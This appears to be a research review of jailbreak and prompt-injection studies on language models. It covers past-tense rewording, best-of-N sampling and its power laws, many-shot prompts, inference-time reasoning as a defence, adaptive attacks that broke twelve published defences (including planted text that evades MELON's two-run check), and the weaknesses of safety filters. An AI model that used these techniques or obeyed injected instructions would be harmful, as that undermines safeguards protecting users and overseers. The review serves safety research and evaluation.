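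They then picked prompts whose outcome depended heavily on the chain. In a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate the larger model's outputs), the first sentence often determined the outcome. In one case, a sentence that described someone else asking for help with a crime led to refusal every time, while a nearly identical sentence that presented the crime as something the model itself was trying to work out led to almost full compliance. In gpt-oss-20b, which was explicitly trained to reason about safety rules, the decision formed more gradually.

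The two studies are compatible. The outcome of most prompts is predictable from the start, but for a minority, the first part of the reasoning can change it. For that minority, the outcome now depends less on the opening words of the answer and more on those of the chain of thought.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that several partly safety-trained reasoning models kept a strong internal signal for refusal through most of their reasoning, then lost it abruptly at the closing tokens, just before the answer. Longer reasoning wouldn't fix that. All of this evidence comes from open models far smaller than the leading products, and it concerns when models decide whether to refuse, so it bears only indirectly on unfamiliar kinds of attack.

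### Requests in the past tense

Even a simple attack can fall outside safety training. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn 100 harmful requests into questions about the past. In a mild invented example, a request for ways to cheat at a pumpkin contest becomes a question about how people used to cheat at pumpkin contests.

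Each request had up to 20 rewordings and counted as broken if any of them worked. The table gives success rates as judged by GPT-4. The last column gives the results of the same test with questions about the future.

| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
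| Phi-3 Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |

Extra attempts explain only part of the jump in success rate, because a single past-tense rewording already worked on 57% of requests to GPT-4o. The measured rate also depends on the judge. With a stricter judge based on Llama 3 70B, it was 65% for GPT-4o and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

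One comparison in the paper shows resistance to a known attack growing while a novel one still succeeds. GCG strings developed against another model worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o. Rewording requests in the past tense worked on 47% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% for GPT-4o, according to the same judge. R2D2, whose developers trained it specifically against GCG, complied with nearly every request reworded in the past tense.

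Andriushchenko and Flammarion think the past-tense attack works mainly because refusal training contained few past-tense examples and models don't generalise to them. The attack did worst on topics such as harassment and sexual content, where telltale words remain after the rewording, so refusal seems to depend partly on such words. Oddly, refusals learned in English often carry over to other languages but not to another tense of English. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest, but didn't test, that models represent the same request similarly across languages and differently across tenses.

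Another possibility is that the models recognised the topic but misjudged the risk. Questions about history are usually more innocent than requests for instructions, and future-tense questions, which aren't about history, worked less often on every model. The reasoning summaries from OpenAI's o1 models also support this explanation, because they often described a request as possibly harmful before the model answered it as history. The o1 answers were also less specific, so some of the counted successes would have been of little use to an attacker.

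Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples was enough to close this gap, but the model refused more harmless requests as the share of those examples in the training mix grew. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. When these examples made up 2% of the mix, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 24%, and refusals of borderline but harmless requests rose from 3% to 6%. At 5%, the attack success rate was zero, but the model refused 22% of the harmless requests. At 30%, it refused 61%. The researchers didn't report whether the training also helped against future-tense versions, so it's unclear whether the model learned to resist more than this one rewording.

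### A proof that some prompt will work

Developers may be unable to close every gap, even if each one closes with a few hundred examples. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that if training makes an unwanted behaviour rare but doesn't remove it, there is always a prompt that brings it back.

They treat the model's distribution over text as a mixture of two components:

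$$P = \alpha P_{-} + (1-\alpha) P_{+}$$

*P*<sub>−</sub> produces badly behaved text, *P*<sub>+</sub> produces well-behaved text, and α is the weight of the bad component before anyone enters a prompt. The proof needs three assumptions:

- α is greater than zero, however small.
- The bad component behaves badly on average after any prompt.
- The components stay distinguishable. On average, each new sentence drawn from *P*<sub>−</sub> raises the log of the likelihood ratio *P*<sub>−</sub>/*P*<sub>+</sub> by more than a fixed amount β.

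The rest is Bayes' rule. A prompt *s* serves as evidence about which component the text comes from, and after it the odds of the bad component are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_{-}(s)}{P_{+}(s)}$$

If the prompt consists of *n* sentences typical of the bad component, the ratio on the right grows roughly as *e*<sup>β*n*</sup>. Any fixed starting odds, however low, lose to exponential growth. Once the odds are high enough, the whole model behaves like *P*<sub>−</sub>. To bring its average behaviour within ε of the bad component's level, on a scale from −1 to 1, a prompt of this length is enough:

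$$n = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

If α is one in a billion, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, the formula says the attacker needs about five sentences. If further training makes the behaviour another billion times rarer, the attacker needs only about four more. Choosing the best of *N* answers adds ln *N*/β sentences, so choosing from sixteen, as the 2022 rejection-sampling models did, would add about half a sentence.

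Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B Chat. They fine-tuned a copy of the model to show an unwanted trait, such as low agreeableness, then prompted the original model with the copy's sentences. The original shifted towards the trait after a few sentences, and a system prompt asking for good behaviour delayed the shift by about one sentence. β was about five times as large in the RLHF model as in the pretrained version. RLHF may therefore make bad behaviour both rarer and easier to single out, though they offer this only as a conjecture. Showing low agreeableness is also very different from giving detailed instructions for a weapon.

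The result requires stronger assumptions than its popular version suggests, in which any behaviour with non-zero probability can come back. If a model lapses once in a million answers and then corrects itself, the lapse isn't evidence of a component that keeps behaving badly. Recovery training like that tried by Qi and colleagues makes it less likely that the assumption of persistent bad behaviour holds, because it weakens the link between a harmful start and a harmful continuation. It is unknown whether any training can break that link for every prompt.

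The theorem also doesn't establish how much effort an attack takes. It guarantees that a short prompt exists, but finding one means sampling from *P*<sub>−</sub>, which an outsider can't isolate. In the experiment, fine-tuning an open model gave a workable substitute for *P*<sub>−</sub>, but this is harder against a product with hidden weights. Attacks that fill a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour resemble the construction in the proof, and a strict limit on prompt length would block some of them.

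The main result doesn't cover systems with outside filters, which can return nothing. The theorems apply to a model that always returns an answer, including one that returns the best of several. An input filter might catch a prompt made of badly behaved sentences, so an attacker would need a prompt that both shifts the model and passes the filter. The proof leaves open whether such a prompt exists. A filter that is itself a language model may also have gaps.

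### What the causes predict about scale

Suppose a developer makes a model larger and leaves its safety data unchanged. The causes lead to different predictions.

| Cause | Expected effect of size alone | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives | Little or none | The conflict comes from what training rewards |
| Mismatched generalisation | Harmful where a larger model can read new kinds of input | Pretraining extends the model's abilities faster than safety training covers them |
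| Shallow refusal | Little or none | Training still rewards a safe opening and rarely tests recovery |
| Learned wording | None, unless larger models generalise further | Small models already understand the past tense |
| Limit argument | None directly | Prompt length depends on α and β, not on the number of parameters |

Wei and colleagues made the first two predictions. The others are inferences, and nobody has tested shallow refusal or the limit argument across a wide range of model sizes.

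None of these causes implies that size alone will protect a model. Size can still help if larger models draw broader lessons from the same examples, as Howe and colleagues saw to a limited extent when they moved an attack string within the prompt. But GPT-4o, though more capable, resisted requests reworded in the past tense no better than GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the limit argument, a larger model with better training might have a smaller α, but the attacker's prompt would have to grow only with the logarithm of the improvement.

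A benchmark that mixes attack families can show almost any trend with scale, depending on the mix. In the 2023 tests, averaging the success rates of the most effective role-play prompt and the full Base64 attack gives 50% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 55% for GPT-4. The averages are close, but role-play success fell by 22 percentage points between the two models while Base64 success rose by 31.

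## What changes when the attacker can spend more?

A model that resists almost all harmful requests when each is sent once can still give in to most of them if the attacker keeps trying. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of plain harmful requests sent once each, and with 78% of the same requests when the attacker could send up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of each. These two attack success rates (ASRs) differ mainly in the attack budget.

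### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$\mathrm{ASR}_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has a probability *p* = 0.001 of working, an attacker who makes *k* = 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success. A tester who tries each request once would see one success in a thousand, while an attacker who uses a simple script to try each request 1,000 times would succeed on most of them. For small *p*, the chance is always about 63% when the number of attempts equals 1/*p*. If training makes each attempt ten times less likely to work, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success.

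But some requests are harder than others, which changes the shape of the curve. Suppose half have *p* = 0.01 and the other half have *p* = 0.00001.

| Attempts per request | Easy half | Hard half | All requests | If every request had the average *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.001% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.1% | 32% | 39% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 10% | 55% | 100% |
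| 100,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 100% |

The success rate rises quickly while the easy requests break, then almost levels off. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 attempts adds only five percentage points. A tester who stopped there might conclude that almost half of the requests were safe, when they only need more attempts. A tester could also overestimate the success rate by measuring an average of 0.5% on single attempts, putting it into the formula, and predicting 99% after 1,000 attempts.

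The formula also assumes that the attempts differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that the difference must come from randomness in the prompts, the target or its defences. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, sending that prompt a thousand times amounts to one attempt. The paper recommends reporting distinct responses as a share of attempts.

Real attackers can do better than the formula predicts because a person learns from each refusal, so *p* may rise over time. They can do worse because a provider can ban accounts. If each failed attempt carries a 1% risk of a ban, an attacker with *p* = 0.001 has only about a 9% chance of succeeding before losing the account, however many attempts they planned. Bans are less effective if new accounts are easy to open.

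### Best-of-N sampling

In a Best-of-N sampling attack, a program resends a harmful request with small random changes to its letters and capitals until one version works or N attempts run out. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 159 HarmBench requests. With up to 10,000 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of the requests against GPT-4o, 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% against Gemini 1.5 Pro.

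Most of the successes on the GPT and Claude models needed far fewer attempts. Within 100 attempts, the attack succeeded on 41% of requests to Sonnet and 50% of requests to GPT-4o, where the run cost $9. The attack also succeeded on 52% of requests to a Llama model with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful content, compared with 94% for an undefended Llama model of the same size.

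After 500 attempts, randomly altered requests had succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as unaltered ones on the strongest models. But when the researchers sent a successful prompt again, it produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. The attack therefore seems to work by finding versions with a somewhat higher *p* and succeeding by chance with one of them.

Repeated sampling also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless answers, the measured success rate after 1,000 attempts per request would be 63%, even for a model that never gave a harmful answer. Hughes and colleagues reviewed every flagged answer by hand for this reason, although they counted incomplete help as a success if it was relevant to the request.

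For most models, the results roughly followed a power law:

$$-\ln(\mathrm{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

On logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope −*b*. Sonnet's success rates of 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000 give a *b* of about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides the left side by about 1.9. The success rate rises more slowly than it would if every request were equally hard, in which case it would have gone from 41% after 100 attempts to more than 99% after 1,000.

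The researchers fitted the results of the first 1,000 attempts to forecast the attack success rate at the full budget of 7,200 or 10,000 attempts. The forecasts were off by 4.6 percentage points on average and were consistently too low for the models with the highest final attack success rates.

### Where the slow tail comes from

For any single request, the failure rate should fall exponentially with the number of attempts, yet the average over many requests follows a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the power law to the very hard requests.

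Let *f*(*p*) describe how the single-attempt success rates are spread across requests, and suppose that near zero it behaves like *Cp*<sup>*b*−1</sup>. After many attempts, the average failure rate is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k f(p)\,dp \;\approx\; \int_0^\infty e^{-kp}\, C p^{\,b-1}\,dp \;=\; C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

where Γ(*b*) is a constant once *b* is fixed. When the ASR is close to 1, −ln(ASR) is almost the same as the failure rate, which gives the power law that Hughes and colleagues saw.

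The requests that survive *k* attempts are mostly those with *p* below about 1/*k*, so the rest of the curve depends on how many such requests there are. With *b* = 0.3, ten times as many attempts break only about half of the remaining requests. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, a true power law requires this kind of concentration of requests with *p* near zero.

They checked the explanation on data from the best-of-N study and found that each request's failure rate did fall exponentially with the number of attempts. Llama 3 8B was the only model whose average success rate rose faster than a power law. Every request succeeded against it within the budget, so there were no very hard requests to slow the average.

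The spread of difficulty also affects how two attacks compare. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that on the first attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes were less effective than a rival attack, but by the fifteenth they were more effective. A ranking based on single attempts can therefore be wrong for an attacker who makes a few more.

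Their forecasting method assumes that the single-attempt rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. It then extends a measured result from *n* attempts to *N*:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_N \approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here α plays the same role as *b*. Suppose two models each have an ASR of 60% after 100 attempts. If α is 0.4 for one and 0.1 for the other, the formula predicts ASRs of 84% and 68% after 1,000. Feng and colleagues used 100 samples per request to predict the ASR at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

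In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes that a fixed power law exists. Biroli ran new attacks on five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. In the resulting theory, the logarithm of the success rate follows a bell curve across requests. Very hard requests are then rarer than a power law implies, and the exponent grows with the number of attempts.

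Biroli fitted the theory to at most 100 altered versions of each request and predicted how many requests would survive 10,000. On two Qwen models, the predictions were off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the beta method. A growing exponent would also explain why the earlier forecasts were too low for the most easily broken models. If Biroli is right, a developer who extends a power law from a small test will underestimate the risk from larger attacks.

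The evidence comes from small models, and its absolute numbers depend heavily on which automatic judge scores the answers. One judge flagged 4.4% of answers as unsafe, and another flagged 0.3% of the same answers. People who checked a sample without seeing the verdicts agreed with only 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. Biroli's theory still predicted the shape of the curve under the stricter judge.

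Biroli also found that the size of the test set affects how the attacker's failure rate falls as the budget grows. Once the budget is large enough to succeed on nearly every request, the failure rate falls exponentially, and the hardest remaining request determines the curve. A benchmark of a few hundred requests can't show how many harder ones exist outside it.

### Filling the prompt with examples

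An attacker can also spend the budget on a single long prompt. In many-shot jailbreaking, the prompt contains a long invented dialogue in which an assistant complies with many harmful requests, followed by the attacker's actual request. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) found that five of these invented exchanges, or "shots", had no effect on Claude 2.0 in tests of harmful requests, while 256 worked consistently. The share of harmful answers was still rising when prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

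This attack became practical because context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once, grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million during 2023. Earlier safety training had handled short versions well enough, but longer prompts turned a familiar weakness into what was effectively a new attack.

Anil and colleagues measured how likely a model was to give a particular harmful answer, which reveals progress before any attack succeeds. With *n* examples in the prompt, the average negative log-probability followed

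$$-\mathbb{E}[\ln P(\mathrm{harmful\ answer})] = Cn^{-\alpha}+K$$

Lower values mean the harmful answer is more likely. On logarithmic axes with *K* = 0, *C* sets the line's intercept and α sets how steeply it falls. The number of examples needed to reach a target value *T* is then (*C*/*T*)<sup>1/α</sup>. The following numbers are invented and use *T* = 1.

| Change | *C* | α | Examples needed |
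|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Model learns faster from examples | 10 | 0.6 | 46 |
| Training raises the intercept | 20 | 0.5 | 400 |
| Training halves the slope | 10 | 0.25 | 10,000 |

Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to have a higher α, and attacks on them needed fewer examples for the same chance of success. This is probably because larger models are better at in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. Anil and colleagues found similar power laws on harmless tasks such as answering trivia questions. If the same mechanism is responsible for both, removing it would also make the model worse at useful work.

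RLHF and supervised training on good answers both raised the intercept, making a harmful answer less likely when the prompt contained no examples. Neither reduced the slope, so each additional example still helped the attacker. Adding many-shot attacks with up to ten examples to the training data didn't reduce the slope either. This extra training might be enough to protect a model with a short context window, but combining the examples with another jailbreak reduced the number the attacker needed.

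Later work suggests that this result depended on how the researchers trained the model. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on attacks with up to 49 harmful examples or 65 insults, paired with appropriate replies. The training made the slope much flatter and eliminated it on some datasets. Attacks with 48 examples, the longest in most of their tests, almost never succeeded against the trained model. The model also refused fewer harmless requests than it had before this training.

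These tests used only lengths that the model had seen in training, so they show resistance to a known attack at familiar lengths. On one dataset a slope remained, and Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, would start to break the model. That was four times the context length they used, but a small fraction of the longest context windows already available in 2024.

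### Longer reasoning as a defence

Besides adversarially training a model in advance, a developer can use more computation each time the model answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, let OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer, without training them on the attacks in the study.

Longer reasoning helped most when the correct behaviour was unambiguous. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker tried to make it answer 42. For a fixed attack budget, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests where a web page contained planted instructions. Longer reasoning also reduced the damage from 35 published jailbreaks.

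More reasoning helped little when an attacker model could rewrite a harmful request up to 25 times. The attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the scoring. One of the attacker's first moves was to remove the harmful purpose from the question, so answering the new version might not have broken any rule. The judge still counted the answer as a success for the attacker if it contained information relevant to the original request. That explanation is reasonable for questions with innocent uses, but it also means the test can't show whether reasoning would have stopped a more clearly harmful request.

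Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They collected 20 successful prompts at each of five reasoning levels, then tried each prompt at the other four.

| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

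The highest level roughly doubled the work of finding a new attack, which is useful but far from enough to stop attackers. The average is imprecise because it is based on 20 successes, and the middle three levels were almost the same. Prompts found elsewhere became about half as likely to work, with little further drop after the third level.

Attackers can also try to make the model reason less. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that did this, and it worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. A provider can at least watch for answers with unusually little reasoning.

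Wu, Xiang and colleagues (*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, 2025) repeated the experiment with 12 open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and found a similar pattern. When they raised the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%, and its success rate at keeping a secret contained in its instructions rose from about 60% to 80%. Longer reasoning made little difference to any of the models on plainly harmful requests.

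The benefit reversed if attackers could read the reasoning. Wu and colleagues checked whether the chain of thought contained the secret or the harmful content, regardless of the final answer. By that measure, one 14-billion-parameter model went from resisting about 90% of prompt injections to fewer than 20%, because every extra token is another chance to write something harmful. How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. A leaked secret does damage wherever it appears, but a planted instruction mentioned in the reasoning may be harmless unless the model acts on it, for example by using a tool.

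More reasoning may help a model respond safely when the harm in a request is hard to see. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested harmful requests that a model has to piece together from a long text. OpenAI's open gpt-oss responded safely 27.0% of the time with low reasoning effort, 64.6% with medium effort and 80.4% with high effort. Going from medium to high effort more than doubled the length of the reasoning for a smaller gain. The improvement was largest where the request was hardest to piece together, which suggests that extra reasoning helps a model recognise what someone is asking more than it helps the model decide how to respond to a request it already understands.

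Reasoning also depends on the model interpreting its input properly. Zaremba and colleagues found that images altered to mislead a model still succeeded 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning, down from 46%. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that extra computation helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data.

To test this, researchers told three image-reading models to ignore text in a picture, then used a search program to look for changes to the picture that would make each model repeat the text. The instruction gave no protection to the model without adversarial training, made no clear difference to the one with a moderate amount, and made the attack much harder only on the one with the most. This evidence concerns images, but if it carries over to text, longer reasoning will help least against the most unfamiliar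 attacks.

### Counting computation instead of attempts

Counting attempts treats every attempt as taking the same effort. Ehghaghi and colleagues illustrate the problem with an attacker who asks two imaginary models to write a defamatory article. One complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth. After ten attempts, both have an attack success rate of 100%, though the second took ten times as much effort.

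Their alternative is a risk-compute curve. After each attempt, they record the share of requests that have broken so far and the average computation spent per request, and they stop spending on a request once it breaks. Running a model takes roughly

$$2 \times \mathrm{parameters} \times \mathrm{tokens}$$

arithmetic operations. An attack that uses ready-made templates needs one answer from the target per attempt. PAIR also has to run an attacker model, and each step of GCG tests 128 candidate strings on the target. The calculation includes the judge's computation too. Plotting success against the total puts all three attacks on the same scale.

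One way to summarize the curve is by the computation needed for attacks to succeed on half of the requests. For the template attacks on Qwen2.5 described earlier, this rose from 8.2 trillion operations for the smallest model to 22.8 trillion for the 7-billion-parameter one, although the success rates were close. But someone attacking a commercial product pays for access instead of running the model, so the developer's computation may not reflect how much the attacker pays.

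The number of attempts needed to break half the requests can also be a poor guide to the number needed to break more of them. In the earlier example with easy and hard requests, breaking 50% takes about 520 attempts per request and breaking 75% takes about 69,000. Ehghaghi and colleagues stopped at ten attempts, so their curves don't reach the budgets at which best-of-N sampling achieves most of its success.

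Their most useful results compare versions of the same model, so size can't affect how much computation an attack needs. Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, went through supervised training, then training on preferences between answers, then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. After ten attempts, templates had succeeded on 50% of requests to the supervised version, 67% after preference training and 90% after reinforcement learning. The computation needed to succeed on half of the requests fell by about half over the same stages. The later training therefore made this model easier to attack, perhaps because its data contained few attacks.

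Which of two models is harder to break can depend on both the attacker's budget and the attack, as a comparison of Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version trained for safety with reinforcement learning, shows. Against PAIR, the original model was harder to break at low budgets, but the safety-trained version was harder to break at higher ones, with a final attack success rate (ASR) of 75%, compared with 98% for the original. Against GCG, the safety-trained version was easier to break at every budget, with a final ASR of 67%, compared with 36% for the original. The safety training had used natural-language attacks, which PAIR produces but GCG does not.

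## How do defences that stop known attacks fare against adaptive attackers?

Most published defences that stop nearly all known attacks fail once an attacker adapts to them. Commercial products have improved more, and an expert may now need hours instead of minutes to break the best-defended ones. But by the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had broken every system it had tested.

An adaptive attacker designs or optimises the attack against the particular defence under test, looking for weaknesses that the developers' own tests missed.

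### Twelve published defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the team's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The original tests were usually weak because they either reused a fixed list of attack prompts that had worked on older models, or ran a general-purpose attack program such as GCG with little compute and without adapting it to the defence.

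Nasr and colleagues used attacks that run in a loop. The attacker proposes attack texts, scores how close each comes to working, and uses the best ones to propose better ones. In the reinforcement-learning version, a language model writes the proposals and training updates its weights after each round of scores. In the search version, a language model rewrites the most promising candidates. The team also tried a gradient method and ran an online contest with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work, and they checked the successful attacks by hand.

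| Defence | How it works | Automated attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Search | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a safety prompt optimised against known jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to disrupt its own processing of harmful content | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
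| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of injected instructions | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model against injections, including in agents | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate filters that flag suspicious input | Search | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Separate filter of the same kind | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed in every case |
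| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | Search | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

The fixed attacks in a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Meta SecAlign had reported an attack success rate of 2% on the same benchmark. Circuit Breakers had already failed on about half of the requests in the best-of-N study, and the trained attacker got past it on every request.

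An attacker can exploit the design of MELON, a defence that runs the agent twice. The first run is normal, and MELON records which tools the agent uses. In the second, it replaces the user's request with an instruction to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the action probably came from text planted in the tool output, so MELON flags it. The search attack got past MELON 76% of the time without any information about the defence, because some planted texts happened to work only in the first run. When the attacker knew the design, the search soon found texts that told the model to behave differently if it was writing a summary.

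Few of these attacks were new in kind. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked against models with prompt-based defences and those that worked against models without them. One successful injection presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task. This trick is common, and repeating the user's request does nothing to stop it. A defence can therefore fail against an adaptive attack even though its developers have seen many similar ones, which is a worse result than failing against an unforeseen kind of attack.

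People still did better than the programs. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time despite having limited information about their targets. The participants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. A scenario counted as broken if any one of several hundred people broke it, so the comparison favours the humans and doesn't show that a typical participant would beat the search program.

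Someone who relies on such a defence can't tell from these results how much computation an attacker would need to break it. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker a large amount because they wanted to know only whether each defence could be broken. A defence that made attacks take a hundred times as much computation would look much the same in the table as one that added nothing. Against the filters, the search also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a real product needn't reveal. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers and are worth having for that reason.

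The study also covers jailbreaks less than its title suggests. It tested only RPO and Circuit Breakers on requests for harmful content, and the other ten defences on prompt injection or closely related ways of redirecting a model. Still, both jailbreak defences failed almost completely.

### Filters on unfamiliar prompts

An attacker can sometimes get past a filter without adapting to it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten openly available filters on 1,445 prompts, 145 of them new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on prompts from public collections, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones.

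These filters are language models, but Young didn't test chat models trained with RLHF, so the results don't show how often an assistant behind the filter would have complied. The new prompts were also fixed in advance, and nobody rewrote them after seeing a filter's answer.

The paper's main comparison exaggerates the drop for some filters, because the public set has a much larger share of harmless prompts than the new set. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with ten of the 145 new ones. A filter that approved everything would score about 38% on the public set and 7% on the new set, even though it would be no worse at recognising new attacks than known ones.

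The paper's totals allow a fairer comparison. For each filter, the paper reports the share of all harmful prompts caught and the number of new prompts classified correctly. Only the filter's handling of the ten harmless new prompts is unknown, so the last column below gives a range.

| Filter | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
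|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | About 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | About 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | About 82% | 43–50% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | About 49% | 19–26% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | About 50% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | About 22% | 19–27% |

The drop is real for the filters that did best on public prompts. But LlamaGuard-3-8B caught roughly the same small share of harmful prompts in both sets, and its apparent 26-point drop comes almost entirely from the different mix of prompts in each set. Diagrams in the paper also show detection falling from 91% to 24%, but no single filter has both figures. The 91% is Qwen3Guard's accuracy on public prompts, and the closest match for the 24% is Nemotron's accuracy on new ones.

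Young suspects that some filters had seen the public prompts in training, but acknowledges that the study can't prove this. The new prompts were also harder to judge. Many put a request in a business or research setting, and one asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering. Annotators agreed closely on the labels, but a filter that approves that question isn't obviously wrong. Because Young wrote the new prompts to get past filters, the low scores are better evidence of a blind spot than of how often attacks succeed in practice.

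In two families of filters, the larger model was less accurate. Google's ShieldGemma was 62.4% accurate with 2 billion parameters and 54.7% with 9 billion, while LlamaGuard 3 was 59.9% accurate with 1 billion and 48.4% with 8 billion. The smaller LlamaGuard caught more harmful prompts, but it correctly approved only 64% of harmless ones, compared with 97% for the larger version. The smaller version seems to have flagged prompts more readily, which raises accuracy on a test made up mostly of harmful prompts.

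The filters Nemotron-Safety-8B and Granite Guardian 3.2 gave a long conversational answer instead of a verdict in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses, respectively. Some of these answers contained the harmful content itself. When this happened, the filters were apparently still behaving like the chat models they were built from.

### Expert attacks on commercial systems

The UK AI Security Institute tests commercial systems with the developers' cooperation, and its experts look for universal jailbreaks, which is a demanding standard. Davies explains in *State of Jailbreaks* that getting a model to say one toxic thing isn't enough for an attacker who wants help with a long harmful process. That attacker needs a method that keeps working over many exchanges.

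The institute found such a method for every system it tested. The forbidden information it extracted was about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would have provided. Some jailbreaks, such as those that use ciphers, make the answers less useful, but the institute's did so only slightly or not at all.

The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, using requests about biological misuse, and found that the amount of work an attack required had changed.

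| | Earlier system | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Expert time to a universal jailbreak | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Attack that worked | A publicly known one | A new one that the expert had to develop |

This is probably the clearest case outside a laboratory in which resistance to known attacks grew but a novel attack still succeeded. Breaking the later system took about 40 times as much expert effort, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours.

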